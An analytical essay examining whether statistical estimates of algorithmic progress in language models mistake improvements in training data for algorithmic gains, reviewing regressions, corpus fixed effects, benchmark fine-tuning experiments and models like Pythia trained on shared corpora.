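Ho and colleagues recognize that a change of corpus can look like algorithmic progress. They cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which training on the Pile instead of CC-100 lowered WikiText perplexity as much as 3.7 years of progress would, at Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of about 10% a year. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, 3.7 years of progress is equivalent to a 40-fold increase in compute. This figure is rough because the 10% is an average over very different models, but it is several times the estimate for the transformer, and it comes from changing only the training text.

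The preprint describes this gain as the effect of including Wikipedia and other high-quality data, but Gao and colleagues replaced the whole corpus in the experiment. English Wikipedia makes up only 1.53% of the Pile by size, even counting the three passes through Wikipedia in each pass through the Pile. If the 40-gigabyte training sample kept those proportions, it held about 0.6 gigabytes of Wikipedia text. We can't tell from the experiment whether most of the improvement came from that small portion, which is very similar to the benchmark, or from the books, papers and other sources.

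Ho and colleagues expect this problem to have only a minor effect on their own estimate because, they say, most of their models trained on larger general collections, so the sample doesn't switch entirely from one kind of corpus to another. They think the problem mainly affects a few models, such as GPT-2, that were developed after large-scale training on web text began but before developers routinely included Wikipedia.

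This argument is incomplete, because two general collections can differ as much as CC-100 and the Pile do. The conference version has a better argument, in which Ho and colleagues sorted their models by whether they had trained on the benchmark's own text. About 2% had used neither its training portion nor its test portion, about 85% had used the training portion but not the test portion, and the rest had used both. This is compatible with the claim about general collections only if many models also trained on other text. They then refitted the equation to the 85% and got a halving time of 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months.

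The refit is the closest the study comes to holding the corpus constant, and it is evidence against the idea that corpora explain most of the measured trend in this sample. If most of these models trained on the same benchmark text, a change of corpus can't be the main reason the later ones did better. But the sorting doesn't show what else each model trained on, so a model first trained on a huge web collection could be in the same group as one trained only on WikiText. The interval is also wide enough to include a several-fold contribution from data.

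The result also doesn't carry over easily to recent commercial models, because they don't train mainly on a benchmark's own training text and their developers spend heavily on improving their training data.

### When developers choose their compute

Whitfill argues that the regression may also get the size of the date term wrong. The equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which is untrue. If quality varies around the trend and developers consider the quality of their own methods when deciding how large a run to train, the regression will mix the effect of scale with the effect of quality.

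He works through the case of data alone, setting aside the limits on network size and the irreducible loss. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·t − β·ε

where t is time in years and ε is how far a developer's data efficiency is above or below the trend. The regression omits ε. If developers with more data also tend to have better methods, loss falls steeply as D rises, and the regression credits all of that to D. It overestimates β. Since D also grew over the years, the regression then attributes too much of the historical improvement to that growth and too little to progress.

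His formula for the bias can be put in a compact form. Let r be the true yearly rate of progress, β_year/β, and let s be the yearly growth of ln D. Let k be the covariance of ln D with ε, divided by the variance of ln D around its own trend. In a large sample, the regression's estimate of r approaches

(r − s·k)/(1 + k)

If r is 0.45 and s is 0.5, the estimate is 0.29 when k is 0.2 and 0.69 when k is −0.2. A modest correlation in either direction therefore distorts the estimate a lot, and collecting more models doesn't reduce the distortion.

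The sign of k is uncertain. Whitfill suggests that companies with the most data may also have the best methods, because strong data engineering and algorithmic skill tend to go together. But a company with better methods can release the leading model without a huge corpus, so it has less reason to build one. Filtering could also make k negative, because a developer that discards most of its text ends up with a smaller D and better data per token. The regression would then overstate progress.

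To gauge the size of the bias, Whitfill ran a simulation using the actual dates and corpus sizes from the 2024 sample. He set the true rate at 0.45 a year, which he describes as 45% annual progress, and generated artificial losses with different correlations between corpus size and hidden quality. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. The true rate implies a halving time of about 18 months, while the first estimate implies four years and the second implies nine months. Whitfill warns against taking the magnitudes too seriously, since they depend on how much hidden quality he assumed.

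Whitfill also points to a possible sign of this bias in the published results. Controlled training runs, in which methods stay fixed, give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 regression gives 0.04. The rate of progress is β_year divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. He calls this a first-pass estimate and says the two figures could differ for many other reasons.

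One of those reasons looks important. The 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss above a floor of 1.82, whereas the preferred 2024 equation has no floor. The two equations nearly agree for a model of Chinchilla's size. Adding 1% more tokens lowers the total loss by about 0.015% under the first and, if the data penalty makes up half the total, by about 0.02% under the second. They differ widely again for a model with 100 million parameters and 100 million tokens, where the first equation gives almost 0.2%. Because the gap depends heavily on scale, dividing every estimate of progress by nine would be a mistake.

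Ho and colleagues concluded that the missing floor probably didn't explain their low exponents, because a version of the equation with a floor gave similar exponents. But the floor for WikiText-103 was zero in that version, so it hardly differed from the original. They think the range of their sample is a more likely cause, since most of their models used amounts of compute at which older and newer scaling laws have similar slopes.

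In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho concedes that his paper treated all developers in a given year as equally good, and he calls Whitfill's note "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill proposes either running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or looking for an outside event that changed developers' compute without changing their methods. To isolate the effect of data, the event would have to change the training corpus without changing model design.

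### Regressions on capability scores

Later studies replaced perplexity with broader measures of ability. This was overdue, since developers no longer judge their models by how well they predict Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues built the capability number in their 2025 study from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with the equation

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, so D no longer stands for tokens. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and α_b sets how steep it is for each benchmark. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

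This equation has to separate a model's ability from a benchmark's difficulty, since a high score can mean a strong model or an easy test. It can do so because developers and evaluators run many models on the same benchmark and the same model on many benchmarks, and the researchers dropped any model with three scores or fewer. Only the scale's zero point and unit remain ambiguous. The researchers set both by convention, using the WinoGrande benchmark as the reference, and this doesn't affect comparisons between models. Corpora and architectures would be just as easy to separate if developers trained many architectures on the same corpus and the same architecture on many corpora.

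On this scale, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But the scores can still depend on how closely the training data matched the tests. Claude models did better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models showed roughly the opposite. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two developers optimized for different things. Developers can do that through their choice of training text, so using a broader set of benchmarks reduces the WikiText problem but doesn't remove it.

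Estimates based on capability scores have shown faster progress. The table shows those that Ho collected for Epoch AI, including 2025 analyses by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Study | Method | Yearly compute multiplier | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Main statistical approach | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Ordinary regression | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
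| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Direct comparison of models | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher (2025) | Direct comparison of models | 16 (overall judgment: 20) | 2 to 200 (80%, overall judgment) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |

None of these estimates separates data from algorithms. As Ho describes them, they all rely on each model's training compute, capability and release date, but not on the quality of its training data. Ho prefers the term "software progress", which covers algorithms and data together.

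In the direct comparisons, a researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reach it, and measures how quickly the compute they needed fell over time. With few models at each level, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, over a year. This calculation attributes the whole saving to the month between the releases, when it actually reflects a difference between two companies whose data and methods had never been the same.

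Ho's best guess is that software progress runs at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He finds this strange because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly gain implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between two networks that are fairly similar in design. This is one reason he takes better data seriously as an explanation. He draws on Beren Millidge, who argues that developers have moved from messy web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want their models to do well. Spending on data also supports this explanation, since Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

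The argument is reasonable but indirect. Large spending on data shows that developers value it, but not how much compute it saves them. The mismatch could also arise because a few old innovations, such as the transformer, save more compute as training runs grow. Ho thinks both explanations contribute. He adds that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than a benefit that depends on scale.

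### Leaving out distilled models

Distillation is the clearest case of data producing an apparent gain in efficiency. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student learns far more from each example than it would from ordinary text. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of a model called BERT with only 3% of BERT's training compute.

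A regression that counts only the student's compute would show a gain of about 33-fold. But the student couldn't exist without the teacher, and adding the teacher's training run brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, which eliminates the gain. A developer who already has the teacher, or who needs many students, still saves compute. The same accounting problem affects synthetic data, the text that one model generates for training another.

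Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the 2024 sample because they expected them to follow different scaling patterns. They also excluded other special cases, such as models that look up text while answering. Ho writes in an essay for Epoch AI that some later studies also tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data, and still found very fast progress. He gives this as a reason to doubt that data can account for all of the progress.

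If the exclusions did remove the distilled models, the result limits how much distillation can explain. But people outside a company often can't tell whether a model was distilled. Ho thinks there is some chance that even o3, one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

The result without distilled models is much weaker evidence about data in general. The date term still includes the effects of every other improvement to training text, such as better filtering, removal of duplicates, a better mix of sources and text that people wrote to order. Excluding distilled models also removes some of the cases where data contributed most, so the remaining sample can understate the role of data across the field.

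## Putting the training data into the regression

Leaving out distilled models removes only one kind of training data from the comparison. A more direct remedy is to add the training corpus to the regression, either as a separate constant for each corpus or through measurements of its contents. For benchmark scores, another option is to give every model the same extra training before the test.

### A constant for each corpus

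The simplest version gives each corpus k its own constant, c_k, which is a fixed effect:

ln L = c_k − b·ln C − g·t + ε

Two models that share a corpus also share c_k, so any difference in their losses must come from compute, date or noise. If a corpus changes ln L by the same amount for every model that uses it, c_k absorbs the data's contribution, and the date coefficient g measures only yearly progress in architecture and training recipe.

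The 2024 equation of Ho and colleagues contains constants that look similar but do a different job. A table in the preprint labels the values of A and B "dataset specific", but the dataset here is the benchmark. A model trained on the Pile and a model trained on raw web pages get the same A and B if both take the WikiText-103 test. The constants therefore adjust for how hard each test is, and the differences between corpora stay in the date term. (Models that trained only on the benchmark's own training portion are an exception. For them, corpus and benchmark go together, so a benchmark constant holds both fixed.)

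Giving each corpus its own constant would leave few models in most samples to estimate the slopes. Suppose a sample has ten models and seven corpora, with six corpora that appear once and one that appears four times. Each of the six models that share no corpus gets its own constant, which the regression can set to fit that model's loss exactly, whatever the compute and date slopes are. If one of the six had a terrible loss, only its constant would change. These six models therefore don't affect the slope estimates, although their perfect fit still raises the R².

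The regression has to estimate a constant, a compute slope and a date slope from the four remaining models. That leaves one degree of freedom, meaning one more observation than the regression needs to fit its coefficients.

| | One constant for all models | A constant for each corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Models that inform the slopes | 10 | 4 |
| Coefficients in the regression | 3 | 9 |
| Degrees of freedom | 7 | 1 |
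| Standard errors on each side of a 95% interval | 2.4 | 12.7 |

The last row matters most because, with one degree of freedom, even a precise-looking estimate can be consistent with either progress or decline. Suppose the date slope is 0.05 a year with a standard error of 0.01. The 95% interval runs from 0.026 to 0.074 with seven degrees of freedom, but from −0.08 to 0.18 with one. Four models would normally also give a larger standard error than ten, which would widen the interval further. Compute and date also have to vary separately across the four models. If the later models are simply the bigger ones, it is again hard to separate scale from progress, now with a much smaller sample.

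A corpus with n models contributes n − 1 comparisons, and estimating the two slopes uses up two of the total. Ten models in five pairs would leave three degrees of freedom, which is better but still very few. Estimating a constant for each architecture as well would require more overlap, because the corpora and architectures would have to form a connected set.

The estimated constants also cannot be used to rank corpora. When only one model was trained on a corpus, the constant reflects that model's architecture, training recipe and luck as well as its text, except for whatever the common date slope captures. The controls improve only the slopes, which are estimated from just the four models that share a corpus.

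### Why family and random effects don't help

Developers often keep their training corpora secret, so a researcher might instead give each model family its own constant in the regression. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in several sizes by the same method, usually on the same text. The constant controls for the corpus even if the researcher doesn't know what is in it.

But it also controls for almost everything else. Members of a family share an architecture and a recipe, and often a release date. Meta released Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in July 2023 and trained all three models on 2 trillion tokens. Because the three share a release date, a regression within that family cannot estimate a date slope. They also share a token count, so the compute slope reflects only the number of parameters.

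Suppose the four models on the shared corpus in the ten-model sample belong to two families with two sizes each. A constant for each corpus lets the regression compare the two families, and any information about progress must come from that comparison. Using a constant for each family instead removes the comparison and leaves only the size difference within each family. The regression can still estimate a compute slope, with one degree of freedom left, but the date column is now an exact combination of the family columns. Family constants can help measure the effect of compute, as in Ho and colleagues' 2025 work on capability scores, but they can't show what changed between families.

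Random effects seem to offer a way to bring the six lone models back. The researcher estimates how widely the corpus constants vary, without fitting each one freely. The difference from fixed effects is one of degree. A fixed-effects regression in effect subtracts the full corpus average from every model's loss, compute and date, which leaves nothing of a model that has a corpus to itself. A random-effects regression subtracts only a fraction of the average:

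1 − √(σ² / (σ² + n·τ²))

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, τ² is the variance of the corpus constants, and n is the number of models on the corpus. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 0.29 for a lone model and 0.55 for each model on the four-model corpus. The lone models keep 71% of their values and again help determine the date slope.

The method works only if the corpus constants are unrelated to the other variables, including the date. It therefore assumes that corpora didn't get better over time, which is the point in dispute. Suppose better corpora reduce ln L by 0.03 a year and better models reduce it by 0.02. Among the lone models, newer ones have better corpora, so their losses fall by 0.05 a year at constant compute. The regression treats corpus quality as noise and attributes the whole 0.05 to the date. The four models on the shared corpus point to the correct figure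 of 0.02, but so imprecisely that they may have little influence on the combined estimate. In that case, the date term still includes most of the improvement from better corpora.

A standard fix is to add the average date and average compute of each corpus as extra variables. The random effects then no longer have to be unrelated to the date, but the date slope again comes only from models that share a corpus, which leaves four models and one degree of freedom.

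### Describing the corpus with numbers

If few models share a corpus, a researcher can describe each corpus by its properties and compare corpora that are partly alike. Two corpora that are never used with the same architecture might still contain similar amounts of computer code, and the regression could use that similarity.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, did this for 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They included only base models, which have no further training after the main run, and only transformers that use all their parameters for every token. For each model they recorded design features, such as the number of layers, the type of normalization and how it encodes word order. They also recorded the number of training tokens, the share in English, and the shares from web pages, code, books, reference works and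 academic text.

Many developers hadn't published those shares, so the researchers estimated them from text the models generated. They gave each model only the marker that starts a text and let it write freely, 5,000 to 10,000 times. A second language model then sorted the results into the same categories. Where the true shares were available, the estimates matched them well for broad categories, with a correlation of 0.92 for web text. Finer features of style matched less closely.

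Liu and colleagues then predicted each model's scores on 12 benchmarks with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. They started with only the parameter and token counts, then repeatedly added the feature that reduced the error most, until further features made almost no difference. They made every prediction for a model that was not used to fit the trees. The table gives the average error for some of the benchmarks, in percentage points.

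| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Parameters and tokens | With added features | Reduction from added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU (exam questions, five examples given) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

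The added features helped on every benchmark, and the gains were statistically significant. The smallest was about 3%, on a set of mathematics questions with a different scoring rule. But the gains were modest next to those from scale. On MMLU, parameters and tokens cut the error by about 8 points, and all the other features cut it by less than half a point more.

The researchers calculated Shapley values to see which features most influenced the predictions. The share of code stood out, as models with more than about 20 to 25% code in their training data tended to do better at programming and worse at tests of everyday language. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Architectural features unrelated to size had only minor effects.

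The sample can't show that data matters more than architecture. Liu and colleagues excluded recurrent networks, state-space models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The remaining models were close variants of one design, but their training corpora ranged from ordinary web text to specialized and synthetic material. Because architecture hardly varied in the sample, it can't explain much of the variation in scores, however important it is elsewhere.

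The trees can also predict well without the true cause. If developers adopted a new way of encoding word order and better text filters in the same years, the encoding can serve as a marker for the filters, and the trees will predict well from either. Once they have one, adding the other reduces the error very little, so the selection procedure may leave it out. The final list therefore doesn't show which features have an effect and which don't.

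The same difficulty affects the study's estimates for individual design choices. After a correction for the tendency of noisy results to look large, models with rotary position embeddings scored about 1.5 percentage points higher than others, and those with grouped-query attention, a way of relating words to each other that uses less memory, scored about 3.4 points higher. These comparisons adjusted for the number of parameters and training tokens but not for what the training text contained. Developers probably used both techniques more in recent models, so some of the 3.4 points may come from newer training text.

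The features taken from free writing describe the trained model as well as its corpus. Two networks trained on the same text can write differently because one learned more from it. A regression that uses these features as measures of data may therefore attribute an effect of the architecture to the data.

Broad categories also miss much of what makes a corpus good. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, CC-100 and raw Common Crawl both consist of web pages, so both would count as 100% web text. Yet the same network did much better on WikiText after training on CC-100. If the recorded features don't capture an effect of filtering, the regression attributes it to the date term or to some feature that changed at the same time.

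Liu and colleagues describe their analysis as observational. They acknowledge that common choices of architecture and data probably changed over time, and that they lack details of optimization. They also tested two of their findings by training new models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of the same source material. Consistent with the regression, about 8% code worked best for language tasks alone, and 15 to 25% was a reasonable compromise between language and programming. The results for web text were mixed. On TruthfulQA, accuracy moved in the expected direction, but a loss-based measure was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%.

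These small runs are better evidence about cause than the 92-model analysis because only the mixture changed. But they covered only the first 10 billion tokens of a planned 100 billion, and they didn't vary the architecture. They support the claim that mixtures matter, but they don't show how much of the progress since 2019 came from better ones.

### Letting each family have its own efficiency

Another option is to build into the equation the different rates at which model families turn compute into ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with 77 base models from 21 families. They first summarized the models' scores on standard benchmarks as weighted averages. One average explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%. The three roughly represent general ability,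 reasoning and programming.

They then related each of these capability measures, S, to training compute:

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

Each family f has its own slope θ_f and constant ν_f. Within families, the general measure rose almost linearly with log C, with an R² above 0.9. But the sample has fewer than four models per family on average, and a straight line can easily fit three or four points closely.

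The equation lets researchers measure a model's efficiency by how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. If a model trained with 10^22 FLOP performs like a Llama 2 model trained with 5 × 10^22, it has a compute multiplier of 5 relative to Llama 2. The multiplier can vary within a model family. If a family's slope is 10% steeper than Llama 2's, a hundredfold increase in its compute improves performance as much as a 158-fold increase in Llama 2's compute, so its multiplier grows by 58%.

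Ruan and colleagues wanted to forecast performance on difficult tasks from performance on simple ones, which didn't require explaining the differences in efficiency. They fitted their equations to weaker models and predicted the results of stronger ones, including GPT-4, quite accurately. The forecasts are based on capability scores, so they can succeed whether a model family's scores come from its training data or its architecture.

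For the same reason, the efficiency terms contain everything that distinguishes one family from another. The sample includes Microsoft's Phi models, trained partly on synthetic text; StarCoder models, trained on code; and BLOOM models, trained on many languages. Each family's θ_f and ν_f reflect its data as well as its architecture, training recipe, tokenizer and division of compute between parameters and tokens. The values also depend on which ability the researcher measures. A family trained on code can look efficient at programming and inefficient at everything else, so it is hard to describe a family's efficiency, or a corpus's quality, with one number.

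A researcher could try to explain the 21 efficiencies with a second regression on properties of each family's corpus and architecture. But that regression would have one row per family, and if every family had its own corpus and architecture, their effects would be as hard to separate as before.

### Giving every model the same practice

The third approach doesn't require any knowledge of the original corpora. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied what happens when developers use knowledge of a benchmark's task during training. They distinguish this from cheating, in which the test questions themselves end up in the corpus. Without including test questions, a developer can add question-and-answer exercises to the corpus or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores.

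Developers began to describe such practices in late 2023. The Qwen models, for example, had instruction data in their main training run, and Google and Meta chose the mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 through repeated tests on benchmarks. The researchers therefore compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023 with this regression:

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θ·New + ε

r is the score from random guessing, and c_e is the compute at which models begin to beat it. New is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at the same compute. It serves as a date term, with a single step instead of a yearly trend. The researchers calculated its uncertainty by model family, because models from the same family are not independent evidence.

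Newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, training them a little further on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. The lead disappeared because older models improved greatly, some of them from the level of guessing, while newer ones improved little.

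The newer models' lead depended on the format of the questions. The usual versions of HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, test which answer a model considers the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on these versions. But they led by 11 or 12 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, according to the ICLR version of their study.

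| Test | Newer models' lead before equal practice (points) | Size of the gap after it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps in the last column is statistically significant. Newer models also lost their lead when the researchers made the reverse change and scored MMLU by the most likely continuation. Much of the newer models' apparent advantage in knowledge was skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the lead, since knowing the answers should help in either format.

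The researchers also produced the effect deliberately by giving the practice material only to older models. These models then led the same models without it by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' leads. Giving both groups further practice removed the leads. Since the experiment changed the training data and held the network fixed, it shows that a small amount of text can produce a lead as large as that of the newer models.

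Before fine-tuning, the older models started to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. On that measure, the questions have a compute multiplier of 23. This is a strikingly small amount of data, roughly 20 million tokens, compared with the trillion or more tokens that most of these models had already trained on.

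Equal practice might have hidden a real advantage of the newer models, for instance if the fine-tuning settings suited them badly. Accuracy fell at first for several of them, including Llama 3 8B, and the researchers lowered the learning rate for those models. They later searched for the best learning rate for every newer model but not for the older ones, which moved the MMLU gap only from −0.5 to 0.5 points. Practice also didn't erase all differences between models, because scores still rose with compute and followed it more closely than before.

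The evidence that no lead remains is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate the newer models' lead after practice at −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The GSM8K estimate is compatible with a real lead of around 6 points. On two harder tests, MMLU Pro and the most difficult part of the MATH benchmark, practice removed only 19% and 33% of the lead, and what remained was significant. The practice material may have suited those tests poorly. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four, and the remaining lead shrank when the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options. But some of the remaining lead could also come from another kind of progress.

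There is a further reason to suspect that the newer models had another advantage. The regression controls for total compute but ignores how developers divided it between model size and training data. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B used similar amounts of compute, but the first is a small network trained on 15 trillion tokens and the second a large one trained on 2 trillion. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the scaling law predicts a loss about 0.06 higher for the smaller model, and closing that gap would take roughly seven times the compute. Yet the two performed about equally well. This calculation is rough because the constants come from other models and other text, but it suggests that better general text or better methods closed the gap. A regression on total compute would count that as no progress.

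For benchmark scores, the study is strong evidence that data contributes heavily to the date term. The researchers found that equal practice also shrank the newer models' apparent gains in performance per unit of compute to about a sixth of their size on MMLU. They suggest that exposure to test tasks may be the main reason some model families in Ruan and colleagues' work look more efficient than others. Regressions on capability scores, including those that produce the fastest estimates of progress, presumably contain some of the same effect.

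Equal practice removes one advantage that comes from data, but the date term θ still combines the effects of better filtering, broader coverage, architecture and recipe. The sample also contains only transformers, nearly all from 2022 to 2024, so the study can't measure how much the move away from recurrent networks contributed.

The result also does not carry over to loss. A perplexity test measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is what the model did throughout training, so there is no unfamiliar question format to practice. Skill at choosing between lettered options does little to help a model predict the text of a Wikipedia article, and a corpus that improves those predictions might do little for multiple-choice scores.

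A researcher could try the same remedy by fine-tuning every model on the same Wikipedia text before measuring perplexity. This would reduce the advantage of models trained on text that resembles the benchmark. But the method assumes that models reach a point where more exposure no longer helps, so that earlier differences stop mattering. That is plausible for the format of an exam, which older models learned from tens of thousands of examples, but much less so for general knowledge of language, because in the scaling law the loss keeps falling as the number of tokens grows. Fine-tuning on a few million tokens of Wikipedia would not make up for training on a trillion tokens of worse text.

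## How few models share a training corpus, and what Pythia and its contemporaries show

A simpler way to remove the effect of the training text is to compare models trained on the same corpus. This requires a corpus that several developers have used with different architectures, preferably in different years. Hardly any corpus meets all these conditions.

### Which models share a corpus

The Pile comes closest to a shared corpus, with seven well-known families of models trained on it. Four came from EleutherAI, the research group that built the Pile: GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia. The others are Cerebras-GPT, from the chip maker Cerebras; RWKV, a recurrent network from an open-source project; and Mamba, from the academics Albert Gu and Tri Dao. These four groups of developers aren't fully independent, because Stella Biderman and Quentin Anthony worked on Pythia and are also co-authors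 of *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023).

Longer lists of models trained on the Pile include some that used it as only part of their training data. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) names Meta's OPT and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 among the models that used the Pile. But OPT trained on a broader mixture, so a regression has to treat its corpus as a separate one. The Jurassic-1 paper discusses the Pile at length without saying that the model trained on it. The Pythia team learned that it had by getting the model to reproduce pieces of its training text, then confirmed this privately with the developers.

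The table below places well-known models by corpus and architecture. It isn't exhaustive, and small research runs would fill more cells. Several entries come from two studies. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a state-space model of the same name, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. For comparison, Gu and Dao also trained a modernized transformer called Transformer++. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Mamba networks of about 420 million parameters on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a version of the Pile without copyrighted text.

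| Training corpus | GPT-3-style transformer | Llama-style transformer | Mamba | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia, Cerebras-GPT | Transformer++, Llama research runs | Mamba | RWKV |
| C4 | – | Llama research runs | Mamba research runs | T5 |
| SlimPajama | BTLM | – | Mamba-2.8B, second version | – |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon-RW | – | Mamba-7B | – |
| Dolma | – | OLMo | – | – |
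| FineWeb-Edu | – | Llama research runs | Mamba research runs | – |
| DCLM-Baseline | – | DCLM's own models | – | – |

Five of the seven corpora are connected through Mamba alone, since each was used to train at least one Mamba model. Dolma and DCLM-Baseline join them only if OLMo and the DCLM networks count as the same architecture as Llama, which is similar but not identical. If every developer's exact design gets its own column, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline each become a separate set, and no regression on these models can compare their text with the other five corpora.

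Broad categories create more links, but they assume that all the networks in a category are equally good. If OLMo's network were slightly better than Llama's, the regression would attribute the difference to Dolma. The links also depend on few models. Under the strict definition, RefinedWeb and SlimPajama each rely on a single Mamba run.

The table also covers little time. More of its models were trained on the Pile than on any other corpus, but all seven Pile families came out between 2021 and 2023. That is a short period for estimating a date effect, especially with so few independent developers.

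### Models that trained only on a benchmark's own text

An older group of models shares a corpus more completely. Before developers began training on large web collections, many language models were trained only on the training portion of WikiText-103 (about 100 million words) or Penn Treebank (about one million). Over several years, researchers trained many kinds of recurrent network, and later transformers, on the same text. A regression on these models alone would hold the corpus fixed across a major change in architecture.

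No published regression appears to do this. Ho and colleagues came closest when they refit their regression to models that had used a benchmark's training portion, but this held the corpus only partly fixed.

The restricted regression also couldn't estimate β, which is needed to convert progress into savings of data. In the 2024 equation, the data penalty depends on B/D^β, and each benchmark has its own B. If every WikiText-103 model trains on the same text, D is the same for all of them, so B/D^β is one number for each benchmark. The regression can estimate that number, but different combinations of B and β would produce the same one.

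The two values of β that Whitfill compared, 0.04 and 0.37, would give rates that differ by a factor of about nine. A researcher could take β from controlled training runs, or let D count repeated passes over the text. Without a step like that, the regression could measure how fast loss fell on fixed text, but not how much more data would have produced the same improvement.

The result might not apply to modern training either. A network trained on the same one million words many times tends to memorize them, so much of the early progress came from methods that prevent this, such as dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Such methods matter less for a model that trains on most of its text only once.

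### Why commercial models can't be placed in the table

None of the leading commercial models appears in the table, because their developers don't disclose enough about the training text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose and found an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) cautions that some of the drop may come from new criteria. But training data was among the most opaque topics, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies scored poorly on data in all three editions.

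Releasing a model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, doesn't solve the problem. Wan and colleagues found that the transparency scores of two open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, while those of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

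Details of the model are often unclear too. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that developers release most models without their training code. Developers can also stop disclosing compute. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, disclosed 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. A researcher may therefore not know a model's training data, its architecture, or its compute, which is the main variable in the regression.

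Because a model with an unknown corpus needs its own constant, it adds nothing to the estimates of the other effects. Better disclosure would help only partly. The index's questions cover the main sources of each kind of data and the mixture of languages and subjects, but two companies could give identical answers and still filter their text differently. Leading developers also build their own corpora, so even full descriptions would mostly add new rows with one family in each. The descriptions would be useful for regressions on corpus properties, like the one by Liu and colleagues, but another developer would need the text itself to fill a second cell in a row.

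### What Pythia identifies

Pythia is the most carefully controlled model family trained on the Pile. Biderman and colleagues built it so that researchers could study how models change with size and during training. Its models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and with the same batch size. The team also saved 154 checkpoints of each model during training and released tools for reconstructing exactly which data the model had been trained on by each checkpoint.

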